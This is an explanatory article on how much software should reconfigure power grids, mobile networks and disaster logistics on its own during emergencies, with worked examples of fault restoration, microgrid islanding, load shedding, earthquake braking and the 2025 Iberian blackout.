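# Human oversight and software autonomy in infrastructure that reconfigures itself during disasters

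## What self-reconfiguring infrastructure is and why human control over it is disputed

Power grids, communication networks, flood barriers and emergency services increasingly run on software that can change their setup while they are working. When a line fails or a pump stops, the software may switch connections, move resources or change the rules it uses to control the equipment. Engineers call any such change a reconfiguration, whether it adjusts one valve or cuts a city off from the grid. Reconfiguration is harder and riskier during a disaster, because many things break at once, operators may lose contact with the equipment, and a wrong change can spread the damage. The people who build, run and regulate these systems disagree about how much the software should do before a person approves it.

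### Self-adaptive systems and the adaptation loop

Researchers call infrastructure that reconfigures itself a self-adaptive system. Its software monitors the system's state and surroundings and changes its configuration to keep meeting its goals. Oliveira and Barbosa (2015) give the example of an emergency call centre that faces an unexpected peak of calls. *ActivFORMS* (2019), a paper on how to engineer such systems, acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition, but most accounts divide a self-adaptive system into two parts. In *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call these the managed system, which does the work that users want, and the managing system, which monitors the managed system and adjusts it. In a telephone network, the managed system carries the calls and the managing system changes their routes.

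The managing system repeats a cycle called the adaptation loop, in which it monitors, analyses, plans and executes. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system, so the loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K. The idea grew out of IBM's autonomic-computing programme of about two decades ago, which aimed to create computers that manage themselves from high-level goals (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Adaptation in Industry*).

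The loop operates, for example, when an excavator cuts a fibre-optic link between two routers, the machines that pass packets of data across a network. *IP Fast Reroute Framework* (Shand and Bryant, 2010), a document from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, describes what happens next in a network built for quick repair.

The first step is monitoring. The router at the near end of the cable can detect the loss of light within a few milliseconds. If it relies instead on regular greeting messages from its neighbour, detection may take tens of seconds, and every packet sent into the cable in the meantime is lost. The next step, analysis, has to establish whether the failure is real, because a few missing greetings can look like a cut cable. Sometimes it also has to establish whether the router at the far end has failed. Checking this allows a better choice of repair but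 lengthens the interruption.

Most of the planning has happened before the cut. The router has already calculated backup routes, and the simplest kind hands the packets to another neighbour. This works only if the neighbour does not send them straight back. Call the router at the break S, the neighbour N and the destination D, and write d for the length of the shortest route between two points before the cut. The neighbour is a safe choice if

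d(N, D) < d(N, S) + d(S, D).

The right-hand side is the length of the neighbour's route to the destination through S. If the neighbour has a shorter route, its packets do not pass through S and cannot return to the break. Suppose the neighbour is 2 units from S and S is 4 units from the destination, so the right-hand side is 6. The neighbour passes the test if its best route has length 5. It fails if its best route has length 6, because that route may run back through S and leave the packets circling between the two.

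To execute the plan, the router changes its forwarding table and the traffic moves to the backup route. Routers then pass word of the cut outwards, typically taking 10 to 100 milliseconds each, and recalculate their own routes. Loading the new tables into the hardware may take several hundred milliseconds more. While some routers have new tables and others still have old ones, packets can circle in temporary loops. The rerouted traffic may also overload the backup link, creating a new problem that the next round of monitoring detects. Shand and Bryant expect the simplest backup routes to cover about 80% of failures, but they give this figure as an illustration, and coverage depends heavily on the network's layout.

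The same thing happens on a much larger scale. When several cables in the Red Sea broke in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted traffic for its Azure cloud service. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet* (2025) reported longer delays on traffic that had crossed the Middle East, but no interruption.

### Three things people call autonomy

A protective relay disconnects a line or a generator when the current or voltage crosses a threshold. This is a fixed automatic response with one condition and one action. An engineer can read both from the relay's settings and test them on a bench, but it is harder to predict what many relays will do together.

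Fast rerouting is different because the program chooses among many prepared configurations, so engineers can in principle examine each one before a fault occurs. Much industrial practice is similarly modest. The practitioners whom Weyns and colleagues surveyed described 83 mechanisms for changing a running system, and 36 were for scaling, which typically means adding or removing computing capacity.

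A program may also compose configurations that nobody has prepared, or change its own rules. Li and colleagues collect early work in which large language models analyse a fault and write the recovery plan, along with designs in which a program stores its successful plans as skills for later use. Nobody can review such a plan before the fault that prompts it, but engineers can still check it when it appears or set bounds in advance that it must respect. The line between prepared and new configurations is not perfectly sharp. The recalculation that spreads through a network after a cable cut also produces routes that nobody prepared, but it follows a fixed algorithm, and anyone with the network map can work out the result.

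The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in bidt's *Autonomous systems*, reserves the word "autonomous" for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. This excludes relays, fast rerouting and even a language model that writes a recovery plan for a goal people have set, although most people would call the language model autonomous without hesitation. Because the definition does not separate these cases, anyone deciding what to permit will find it more useful to ask what the program may change and whether anyone has seen the options beforehand.

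### Where the person stands

Four phrases describe the position of people in relation to such software.

- Human in the loop: the software carries out a change only after a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the change.
- Human out of the loop: the software acts within preset limits and nobody supervises the individual action.
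- Human in command: people set the goals, limits and rules within which the software acts.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list three of these as ways to secure oversight and omit the fourth, human out of the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply all four to critical infrastructure and regard the difference between "in" and "on" as the crucial one. The difference is clearest when nobody responds, because a system with a human in the loop then makes no change, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. If a storm cuts the link to the control room, a system with a human on the loop in practice has a human out of the loop.

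People can be in command whichever of the other three positions applies, since somebody set the limits even for a relay that acts unsupervised. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, points out that all these phrases mean little until one says which loop is in question. In the cut-cable example, nobody approves the switch to the backup route, which takes milliseconds, but an engineer may well approve a larger shift of traffic an hour later. Managers decided years earlier how much spare capacity to buy. One network can therefore have people in several positions at once.

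Mixtures of this kind seem to be normal in industry. In the survey by Weyns and colleagues, 100 practitioners had worked on self-adaptive systems. Of these, 47 reported a mix of semi-automated and fully automated solutions, 31 mainly semi-automated ones and 19 mainly fully automated ones. One of the remaining three wrote "fully-automated till first incident". The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and the respondents built all kinds of software, so the figures are weak evidence about power companies or emergency services.

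### Stopping safely and continuing safely

An industrial saw that stops when someone opens the guard is safe, and emergency stop buttons rely on the same principle. Switching off an electricity supply or an emergency telephone line does not make it safe, because losing the service can itself cause harm. A caller who gets no answer may die. The blackout of April 2025 in Spain and Portugal paralysed cities and left passengers stuck on trains, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

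An action that protects a piece of equipment can endanger the service. When a relay disconnects a generator, it protects the generator but removes its output from the grid. If enough relays do this within a few seconds, the grid goes down even though each generator is unharmed. Anyone who calls a reconfiguration safe therefore has to specify whether it is safe for the equipment or for the people who rely on the service.

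To continue safely, a system needs a reduced state in which the service still runs. A grid operator can disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied, which is called load shedding, and a damaged network can carry emergency calls while dropping video. These states are harder to design than a stop button, and they require choosing who loses service, which is not a purely technical matter.

Operators can switch off the managing system and leave the managed system running in its last configuration, so stopping the automation does not have to stop the service. This is often a sensible precaution, but during a flood or a cascade of failures, that configuration may become unsuitable within minutes.

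Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish errors of commission, in which a system acts inappropriately, from errors of omission, in which it fails to act when it should. A designer can accept many omissions to avoid one bad action if the system can stop safely, but if stopping causes harm, the designer has to weigh both kinds of error and the time a person takes to approve a change.

### The two fears

One side fears that software will make mistakes quickly and across many sites. A technician who throws the wrong switch usually affects one site and may notice before touching the next, but a faulty program can repeat the same mistake everywhere within seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen add that AI systems learn from past data and can behave unpredictably in the unfamiliar conditions of a serious crisis. A failure in electricity or communications then spreads to everything that depends on them. In October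 2025, automation at Amazon's cloud division left a major database service with an empty address record that the automation could not repair, and engineers had to correct it by hand, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

Those who favor software autonomy worry that human operators will act too late or approve actions they cannot check. Some electrical failures spread faster than an operator can read an alarm. Stress also narrows operators' attention, and a flood of alerts makes it harder still to focus. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, who build software for emergency-response drones, point out in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) that a static picture of the system can be out of date within seconds, while the operator is still working out what it means. Approval based on such a picture delays the response and adds very little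 safety. During the Iberian blackout, operators could not connect the remaining voltage-lowering equipment in time because they had to switch it manually, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, on its expert panel's findings.

Each incident partly supports both sides. Automatic generator disconnections helped bring down the Iberian grid, and Amazon uses automation because it has to keep hundreds of thousands of address records current for the service.

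An override button does not guarantee human control either. Cleland-Huang and colleagues cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software acting on incorrect data about the aircraft's angle kept pushing the nose down. The pilots struggled to pull it up but could not prevent the crashes.

Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that software should act within bounds that people set, and that neither full automation nor simple human override is enough. They argue from the literature and did not test one arrangement against another. Their conclusion is still a reasonable starting point, because the two fears concern different circumstances. The case for letting software act is strong when a failure spreads in milliseconds and the response is local and easy to undo, but much weaker when there are twenty minutes to spare and the change would affect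 a whole region. Most of the disagreement concerns changes that are both urgent and far-reaching.

Someone who has to settle how far a particular system may change itself therefore faces a series of decisions, each of which leans on the earlier ones:

1. which reconfigurations the network can and should make when parts of it fail;
2. whether there is time for a human decision;
3. who decides each kind of change;
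4. which limits to put beyond the software's reach;
5. how to keep automated functions from working against each other;
6. what task to give operators that they can actually perform;
7. whether a learned controller or a language model may act at all;
8. what argument and evidence would show that a system which will go on changing is acceptably safe;
9. what the law requires, and who answers for the harm if something goes wrong;
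10. when to extend the software's autonomy in use, and when to withdraw it.

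## How networks reconfigure themselves during a disaster

Local electricity networks are the best-documented case of automatic reconfiguration. Power leaves a substation on a line called a feeder, which is divided into sections by switches. Tie switches link neighbouring feeders but normally stay open, so that each feeder supplies only its own customers. When a tree brings down a wire, a circuit breaker cuts off the whole feeder or a large part of it, even though only one section is damaged. The other customers could have power again as soon as someone isolates the damaged section and supplies them from another direction, such as a neighbouring feeder.

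### Restoring electricity around a fault

Power distribution networks can reconfigure themselves automatically through fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR). According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), sensors along the line first detect the surge of current into a fault. The software then opens the switches on both sides of the damaged section and closes a tie switch, so that a neighbouring feeder supplies the healthy sections. The damaged section has no power until a crew repairs it.

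A manual for control-room software, Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021), lists the checks between these moves. The software ignores an outage if the breaker recloses and ends it almost at once. Otherwise it requests fresh measurements from the devices on the feeder and waits for them up to a time limit. The fault should lie between the last sensor that registered the surge and the first that did not. The software then checks for anything that should block switching, such as a safety tag or a crew's truck. For each tie switch, it uses the loads from just before the fault to calculate whether the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra demand. It generally chooses the feeder with the most spare capacity.

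In automatic mode, the software carries out a plan without review if the plan causes no overload and meets no block. Otherwise, an operator has to review the plan first. The same program therefore puts a person on the loop for easy faults and in the loop for difficult ones. The manual also lists a setting whose name suggests that a utility can let plans with violations run automatically.

A small example shows what the speed is worth. A feeder has four sections of 1,000 customers each. The fault is in the section nearest the substation, so the other three are healthy but depend on a backup line, and the repair takes 120 minutes. Utilities measure the loss in customer-minutes, the number of customers without power multiplied by the minutes they wait. If the backup line can carry all the healthy sections, the loss is

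L = (customers on the damaged section × repair time) + (customers on healthy sections × switching time).

If a crew switches the supply by hand after 60 minutes, the loss is 1,000 × 120 + 3,000 × 60 = 300,000 customer-minutes. An hour is plausible, since *Distribution Automation for Feeder Fault Isolation and Grid Reliability*, a page on Electricity Forum's trade training site, gives 45 to 90 minutes for manual switching. Automatic switching after one minute cuts the loss by 59%, to 123,000. Faster software could reduce the loss by at most another 3,000, because the other 120,000 customer-minutes come from the damaged section.

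If the backup line can carry only one of the three healthy sections, the other two have to wait for the repair, however quickly the software acts.

| When the supply switches over | Loss if the backup carries all three sections | Loss if it carries only one |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| After 60 minutes, by a crew | 300,000 | 420,000 |
| After 5 minutes, once an operator approves | 135,000 | 365,000 |
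| After 1 minute, automatically | 123,000 | 361,000 |

The advantage of automatic switching over a crew shrinks from 59% to 14%, and the software now has to choose whom to restore. It cannot choose by customer-minutes, because each section has 1,000 customers and the total is 361,000 whichever one gets the power. The total would be about the same if the three sections took turns. Oracle's manual lists adjustable weights for the number of customers a plan restores and for the number of critical customers. A section with a hospital would presumably come first if the utility has marked the hospital as critical. But the hospital may have its own generator, while someone at home on a breathing machine may count as one ordinary customer. Whoever sets the weights decides which section comes first, perhaps years before the storm.

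The check for overloads does not catch this problem. A plan that supplies one section and leaves two dark overloads nothing, so it could pass as an easy case. Yet waiting for a person's approval does the least harm in such cases. Waiting five minutes instead of one adds 4,000 customer-minutes of outage when the backup line can carry only one section, compared with 12,000 when it can carry everyone. But if a large storm causes forty feeders to fail together and one operator needs five minutes for each plan, the last plan waits 200 minutes, by which time a crew could have finished the repair.

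The Department of Energy collected results from five utilities that used FLISR 266 times between April 2013 and March 2014. The technology cut the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and the customer-minutes by up to 51%, compared with what the utilities estimated would have happened without it. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, and switching that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more. The results differed in a revealing way:

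- Automatic switching reduced the number of customers interrupted by 55%, against 35% with an operator's approval.
- It reduced customer-minutes by 53%, against 47%.

The gap is much wider on the first measure because the industry counts only interruptions of five minutes or longer. In the example above, with enough backup capacity, 1,000 customers count as interrupted with automatic switching, and 4,000 do if approval comes after five minutes. The extra 3,000 wait only four minutes longer than they would with automatic switching. A utility whose regulator rewards it for fewer interruptions therefore has a stronger reason to remove the approval step than its customers do.

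Even the six-point difference in customer-minutes is uncertain, because the two groups of outages were not alike. The utilities estimated that without FLISR, the average interruption would have lasted about 65 minutes in the group with operator approval and 89 minutes in the automatic group. The headline total is 38 million customer-minutes saved, but the detailed tables add up to only about 18 million, perhaps because they cover fewer events. The outages were also mostly everyday faults. Vegetation caused a quarter of them, equipment failures 18% and accidents 9%.

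### Automatic restoration in recent hurricanes

Hurricanes test the same equipment under worse conditions. Duke Energy (2026) reports that automatic rerouting now covers 82% of its roughly 2 million customers in Florida, more than twice as many as in 2020. It estimates that the technology saved customers about 3.3 million hours of outages during Hurricane Milton in 2024, 1.8 million during Helene and 208,000 during Debby. Service often returned in under a minute, in both hurricanes and normal weather, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy’s Self-Healing Technology Avoided More Than 950,000 Extended Power Outages*.

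Another Florida utility, Florida Power & Light (FPL), estimates that its smart-grid technology avoided about 824,000 customer outages across the same three storms (FPL, 2024). During Debby, the technology avoided nearly 85,000 outages, while crews restored power to over 250,000 customers, according to Space Coast Daily's *Florida Power & Light Company Restores Power to Over 250,000 Customers* (2024). That is about one avoided outage for every three that needed a crew. Most of the benefit comes outside hurricanes. FPL's *Annual Distribution Reliability Report* (2026) puts the total since 2011 at more than 17 million avoided interruptions, so three hurricanes in one season contributed about as much as nine average months.

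The most recent test was Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Walton (2026) reported in *160K customers without power in Southeastern US* that outages in the southeastern United States peaked at about 950,000, and that 160,000 customers were still without power as the recovery entered its third day. The utilities said that modernising the grid had kept the power on for more customers and sped up repairs. Software was only one of their improvements. Florida Power & Light also said that its underground lines had performed eight times better than its overhead ones.

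All these numbers come from companies that want to justify large investments, and each depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They make it hard to argue that automatic restoration fails in hurricanes, but they are less useful for judging how much it can achieve when the damage is severe. *Integrating a fault location isolation and restoration system*, from the manufacturers' association NEMA, promises restoration within seconds only if most of the distribution system is still working. After Helene, which cut power to more than 1.5 million customers according to WHQR's *Duke Energy prepares for hurricane season with “self-healing” upgrades* (2026), many communities had no intact line to switch to. In the example, if a second tree falls on the backup line, the loss returns to 480,000 customer-minutes, with or without automation.

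### Running part of the grid alone

If every neighbouring line is dead, some customers can still get electricity from nearby generators and batteries through a microgrid, which is a group of buildings with its own power sources and a switch connecting it to the public grid. Opening the switch and running on local power alone is called islanding. A controller measures voltage and frequency at the switch, and when either leaves its permitted range, the controller can open the switch within a fraction of a second to a few seconds. This emergency separation happens without human approval. People can also order islanding hours before a storm, which puts less stress on the equipment because the controller can first match local supply to demand.

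When the switch opens, the microgrid loses the public grid that set the voltage and frequency for all its devices. Many solar installations can only follow an existing signal, so a generator or a suitable battery inverter has to provide one immediately. Supply and demand must also match almost immediately. If demand is 5 megawatts and the microgrid has a 2-megawatt generator and a battery that can add 1 megawatt, it has to disconnect at least 2 megawatts of customers. Without this load shedding, the frequency falls until protective relays shut everything down.

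Rationing stored energy is a slower problem. If the battery holds 4 megawatt-hours and the generator produces 2 megawatts, the microgrid can supply 3 megawatts for four hours. If the outage lasts two days and the generator has enough fuel, the microgrid can supply an average of only 2 + 4/48, or about 2.1 megawatts. Whether to power more buildings this evening or save the battery for tomorrow night depends on when the repair will come, which the controller can't measure. The first cut happens too fast for a person to decide, but people have hours to decide how to ration power afterward.

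Reconnecting a microgrid to the main grid is riskier than disconnecting it. The two sides must have nearly the same voltage and frequency, and their alternating currents must rise and fall together, or a damaging surge will flow when the switch closes. Electronic checks can verify these conditions, but they cannot establish whether a repair crew is touching a line it believes to be dead, so a microgrid should rejoin only after the utility has confirmed that the line is clear.

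### Covering for a dead mobile site

Mobile networks can sometimes fill a gap by extending the coverage of the stations that still work. A failed base station usually raises an alarm or stops responding. Some failures are harder to detect because the station's status appears normal even though no phone can use it. The software then has to infer the fault from a sudden drop in traffic and from the signal strengths that nearby phones measure. In a disaster this inference can be wrong, because calls also stop when everyone evacuates a district.

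Once the software has identified a dead site, it can change the neighbouring stations in two main ways. One is to tilt their antennas. Antennas usually point slightly downwards, and the centre of the beam reaches flat ground at a distance of

antenna height ÷ tan(downward angle).

The software can extend a station's range by reducing the downward tilt of its antenna. If the antenna is 30 metres up, the centre of its beam meets the ground about 285 metres away at a tilt of 6 degrees and about 570 metres away at 3 degrees. Raising the transmitting power also extends the range, but by less. If the signal weakens with roughly the 3.5th power of distance, as it may in a built-up area, doubling the power extends the range by only about 22%. The software also has to update the lists that tell phones which stations they can move to.

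An electric motor or an electronic control can change an antenna's tilt quickly. Confirming the outage and measuring the effect of each step is slower, so the whole process tends to take minutes. The network operator can let the software make these changes within set limits on angle and power, or require an engineer to approve them.

When neighbouring stations extend their coverage to replace a failed site, their existing users share the same capacity with more phones, and a raised beam may weaken the signal close to the mast. If the failed site carried 600 calls and two neighbours have room for 200 more each, 200 callers get no connection even where the signal is strong. Phones cannot transmit with more power than before, so a phone may show a usable signal and still fail to reach the station. Higher transmission power also drains the backup battery sooner at a station that has lost its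 electricity supply, and another automatic function may be conserving that battery at the same time.

### Networks that people bring in

When all the stations in a valley have failed, tilting antennas does not help, so telephone companies and emergency services bring in equipment such as base stations on trucks, transmitters on drones and satellite terminals. Any temporary station needs one link to the phones around it and another to the wider network. A drone with only the first link can connect people within the valley, but they cannot call a hospital outside it.

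People usually decide where to send the equipment. They have to weigh how many victims are likely to be in an area against whether the roads there are open, and they must keep drones away from rescue helicopters. Once the stations are running, software can choose radio channels, pass traffic from one station to the next and find another path when a link drops. These changes take seconds or less, whereas a truck may need hours to arrive. If the software can also move the drones, it can keep them near a crowd that is heading to a shelter, but someone who stayed behind may lose their last signal.

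Flight time limits what drones can do. If a drone can spend 20 minutes in position and then needs 70 minutes to fly back, recharge and return, continuous coverage of one spot takes five drones (90 ÷ 20 = 4.5, rounded up). A drone powered through a cable from the ground can stay up much longer, but it cannot go far from the vehicle that powers it. Satellites avoid both problems and can connect some ordinary phones directly, but they have limited capacity and reception is poor indoors.

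When links are intermittent, a network can use store-and-forward messaging, in which each device keeps a message until it comes within range of another device that may carry it closer to its destination. The software detects the contact, compares what the two devices hold and copies the missing messages. Nobody approves each transfer, but the designers decide in advance how many copies of a message may exist, which messages go first and when they expire.

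Such a network may be slow even when it is working perfectly. Suppose a supply truck collects messages from a village with no signal every three hours, then drives for an hour to a town with a connection. A message written at a random moment takes two and a half hours on average to reach the town, and up to four. That delay is acceptable for a list of missing medicines but dangerous for an order to open a floodgate, because the water may have changed completely by the time the order arrives. Any control command sent this way therefore needs a short expiry time.

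### Moving supplies and people

Emergency managers also reallocate supplies, vehicles and staff. Software can support this by applying the same adaptation loop to a whole region. *Towards Self-Adaptive Disaster Management Systems*, by Johnson, Cámara and colleagues, presents such a design for central Auckland, New Zealand. Its map has seven locations joined by roads, and each location has a formal requirement for staff, medical supplies, and facilities such as beds.

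In one scenario, a clinic needs at least 50 units of medical supplies. In the monitoring step, an audit finds only 20, and the staff report so many casualties that the clinic now needs 70. The analysis step compares the stock with the need and finds a shortage of 70 − 20 = 50 units. The planning step looks for nearby places with a surplus and proposes moving 20 units from one and 30 from another. Disaster managers approve the plan, and emergency workers drive the supplies to the clinic.

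The shortest road may be blocked, so the software also calculates which route is most likely to succeed. For the delivery of 20 units, the best route has two stretches, with a 0.89 and a 0.97 chance of getting through, so the chance of completing the whole route is 0.89 × 0.97 = 0.86. A route through another location has a chance of only 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62. If heavy damage reduces the chance of getting through the second stretch of the chosen route to 0.1 while the vehicle is on its way, the software recalculates and sends the driver through a third location.

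Johnson and colleagues also include the worker making the trip in the calculation. They assign a worker already on duty a 0.85 chance of being willing to go, to account for fatigue, and a highly experienced worker a 0.90 chance of completing the trip. The overall probability falls to 0.86 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.66. In this model, the worker adds more uncertainty than the roads do. But the researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and multiplying them assumes that the risks are independent. A flood that closes one road may well close the detour too, and treating the two separately would then overstate the value of the backup route.

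The example also contains a mistake. The clinic's staff ask for two more colleagues as well as more supplies, but the updated formal requirement still specifies five staff, the number already there, so the analysis finds no shortage of people. Even if software proves that a plan meets the formal requirement, the clinic can still be two people short because someone entered that requirement incorrectly.

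The Auckland design is a concept that nobody has tried in a disaster. *Adaptable socio-cyber physical systems for supporting disaster response* (Madanian, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same research group, shows what the design would have to improve on. It draws on the experience of a Red Cross worker who drove a relief vehicle in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Managers briefed the crews each morning on supplies, road closures and the weather. Workers counted stock by hand. Crews rarely had specific drop-off points, so they drove through the worst-hit streets with a loudspeaker and stopped when someone waved. Often they had no contact with the managers and could report what people needed only when they returned to base. Managers sometimes used these reports in the next morning's briefing.

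This adaptation loop runs about once a day. Crews brought hot meals to places that needed water and cleaning kits, and food went to waste. They also met flooded roads and fallen power lines that nobody had mentioned at the briefing. Planning software working from the same information would not have prevented these mistakes. Madanian and colleagues similarly conclude that better communications could have solved most of the problems. This evidence comes from one person's deployment, but it suggests that a relief agency would gain more at first from a reliable way to report needs than from automatic plans.

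### Central and distributed control

With any of these designs, a utility must decide where to run the software. National Grid, a utility in the northeastern United States, uses a central system that communicates with field devices and reroutes power by itself. It covers a fifth of the company's customers in Massachusetts, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid's implementation of fault location isolation & service restoration (FLISR)* (2025). The Department of Energy describes two other arrangements. Pepco Holdings, which serves Washington and nearby states, put its restoration programs on toughened computers inside substations. Gulf Power in Florida installed pairs of controllers for some critical customers, which exchange messages directly over optical fibre and switch to another source of power.

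A central controller has information from the whole network, which helps when several parts fail together. For example, two damaged feeders might share a backup line with room for 1,000 more customers. If each feeder's local controller measures the spare capacity and connects 1,000 customers, the 2,000 extra customers overload the line. Its breaker opens, and its original customers lose power too. A central controller would assign the capacity only once. Local controllers can also do this by messaging each other to reserve capacity, as long as the links between them work.

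Losing those links is normal in a disaster. NEMA notes that distributed systems can keep operating when field devices lose contact with the utility's central operations, and that they respond quickly because they do not have to wait for instructions. The utilities in the Department of Energy's study concluded that their communication networks had to be more resilient than the power lines. NSTAR, a utility in Massachusetts, found several places where its radio coverage was too weak for the new switches. Battery failures, which disable a switch under either central or distributed control, were among the most common maintenance problems.

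An error in a central computer's map or software can misdirect switches across a whole region, while an error in one local controller usually affects a few feeders. Distributing control does not help much if every local controller runs the same faulty program. It can also make configuration more work. Southern Company, which owned Gulf Power at the time, needed 20 templates for its different feeder layouts, but its suppliers had first offered two or three.

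Distributed controllers can also lose contact with each other. Each isolated group may then treat the others as failed and try to take over their work. Computer engineers often solve this by letting only a majority act. If five controllers split into groups of three and two, the group of three continues and the pair makes no changes. This prevents contradictory decisions, but the people who depend on the pair may need a reconfiguration just as badly. Power networks can relax the rule by using local measurements, since a controller can test whether the line beyond a switch is live before closing it.

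Many utilities combine central and local control. Alabama Power had about 75 centrally controlled self-healing networks and about 365 feeders that reconfigured themselves without central control. When a fault is inside a substation, Oracle's central software waits for a set time so that the substation's own automation can finish first. Internet routers follow a similar order when a cable breaks. They make a quick local repair, then recalculate routes across the network. This division suits most disasters because the first repair is urgent and local, and the central system can improve on it later with fuller information.

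Local reconfiguration works only if the controllers have the information they need when they lose contact with the central computer. They can store the priorities for restoring customers and the last known loads, though both become outdated as people evacuate or plug in heaters. Gaps in safety information are more dangerous. If a tag that protects a repair crew exists only in the central computer, a local controller that has lost contact may close the switch and put power back on the line where the crew is working. The block that prevents this therefore has to be at the switch itself.

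## Working out whether there is time for a human decision

An operator can spend five minutes approving a plan to restore electricity, because customers who are already in the dark lose little by waiting. Other failures leave no such margin. To find out whether a person can make the decision, an engineer compares the time available with the time a person needs. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment when action no longer prevents the harm. The time needed is a sum:

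time needed = noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + the equipment's own delay.

Suppose a gauge 60 kilometres upstream of a town registers a flood wave travelling at 1.5 metres per second. The wave will arrive in about 11 hours. Forecasters take an hour to confirm the reading, a crew takes an hour and a half to reach the flood gates, and the gates take two hours to close. That leaves officials more than six hours to decide, so a lack of time is no reason to let software close the gates. In a steep valley where the water arrives in two hours, the same crew would be too late even if the officials decided instantly.

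The engineer should use slow response times in this calculation, not the average. If operators take eight minutes on average but one in five takes more than fifteen, at least one operator in five will miss a twelve-minute limit, even though it is four minutes longer than the average.

| Event | Typical time available | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second | Protection relays |
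| Sudden loss of a large power station | A few seconds | Automatic load shedding |
| Earthquake near a high-speed railway | From nothing to tens of seconds | Automatic brakes |
| Flash flood in a steep valley | Minutes to a few hours | Automatic alarms, and people with a rehearsed plan |
| Flood on a large river | Hours to days | People using forecasts |

### Load shedding and earthquake braking

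Load shedding has to work within seconds because a grid stores very little energy, most of it in the spinning masses of its generators. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls from its normal 50 hertz. At first it falls at roughly

50 × missing share of supply ÷ (2 × H) hertz per second,

where H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could provide their full output from stored energy alone. If H is 4 seconds and a tenth of the supply disappears, the frequency drops by about 0.6 hertz per second. In continental Europe, relays begin to disconnect customers at 49 hertz, which this grid reaches after 1.6 seconds. Power stations start disconnecting to protect themselves at about 47.5 hertz, which it would reach after 4 seconds. The relays therefore have 2.4 seconds to restore the balance. They disconnect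 customers in stages, each at a lower frequency, so that the cuts stop once supply matches demand.

Even relays can be too slow. In July 2025 an overloaded line in the Czech Republic disconnected and the area's other connections followed, leaving it islanded with too little generation. Load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). In the earlier example, if half the supply disappears, the frequency falls from 49 to 47.5 hertz in less than half a second.

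Japan's high-speed railways face a similar race. Seismometers along the coast and the tracks detect the first, weak waves of an earthquake and cut the power to the trains, which then brake automatically. Suppose an earthquake starts 100 kilometres from the track and 30 kilometres from a seismometer. The weak waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and reach the seismometer after 5 seconds, and the system takes 2 more seconds to raise the alarm. The destructive waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second and reach the track after 29 seconds. By then, a train that was running at 270 km/h has braked for 22 seconds and slowed to about 200 km/h, losing 45% of its kinetic energy. If a controller took 10 seconds to confirm the alarm before braking began, the train would still be travelling at about 230 km/h when the destructive waves arrived.

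The train has not stopped in either case, so the time available is not always a sharp deadline. Each second of delay makes a derailment somewhat worse. If the earthquake starts directly under the track, there is no warning, and only measures the railway took beforehand can help, such as guards that keep derailed wheels near the rails.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and power took up to 16 hours to return in parts of Spain, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the final report that a panel of 49 European experts published in March 2026.

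The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Spain relied on its power stations to absorb much of the surplus, but several large conventional ones absorbed less than they should have. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Operators could also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but had to do so by hand.

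Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators cut exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain. This damped the swings but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power. The operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the swings pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 they had about 58% of the reactors' capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E.

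The table combines ENTSO-E's figures with the more precise times in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise from a normal level, below 420 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
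| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opens |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects and the grid collapses |

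In the first 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Alalem Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars when it disconnected. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants until their relays disconnected them too.

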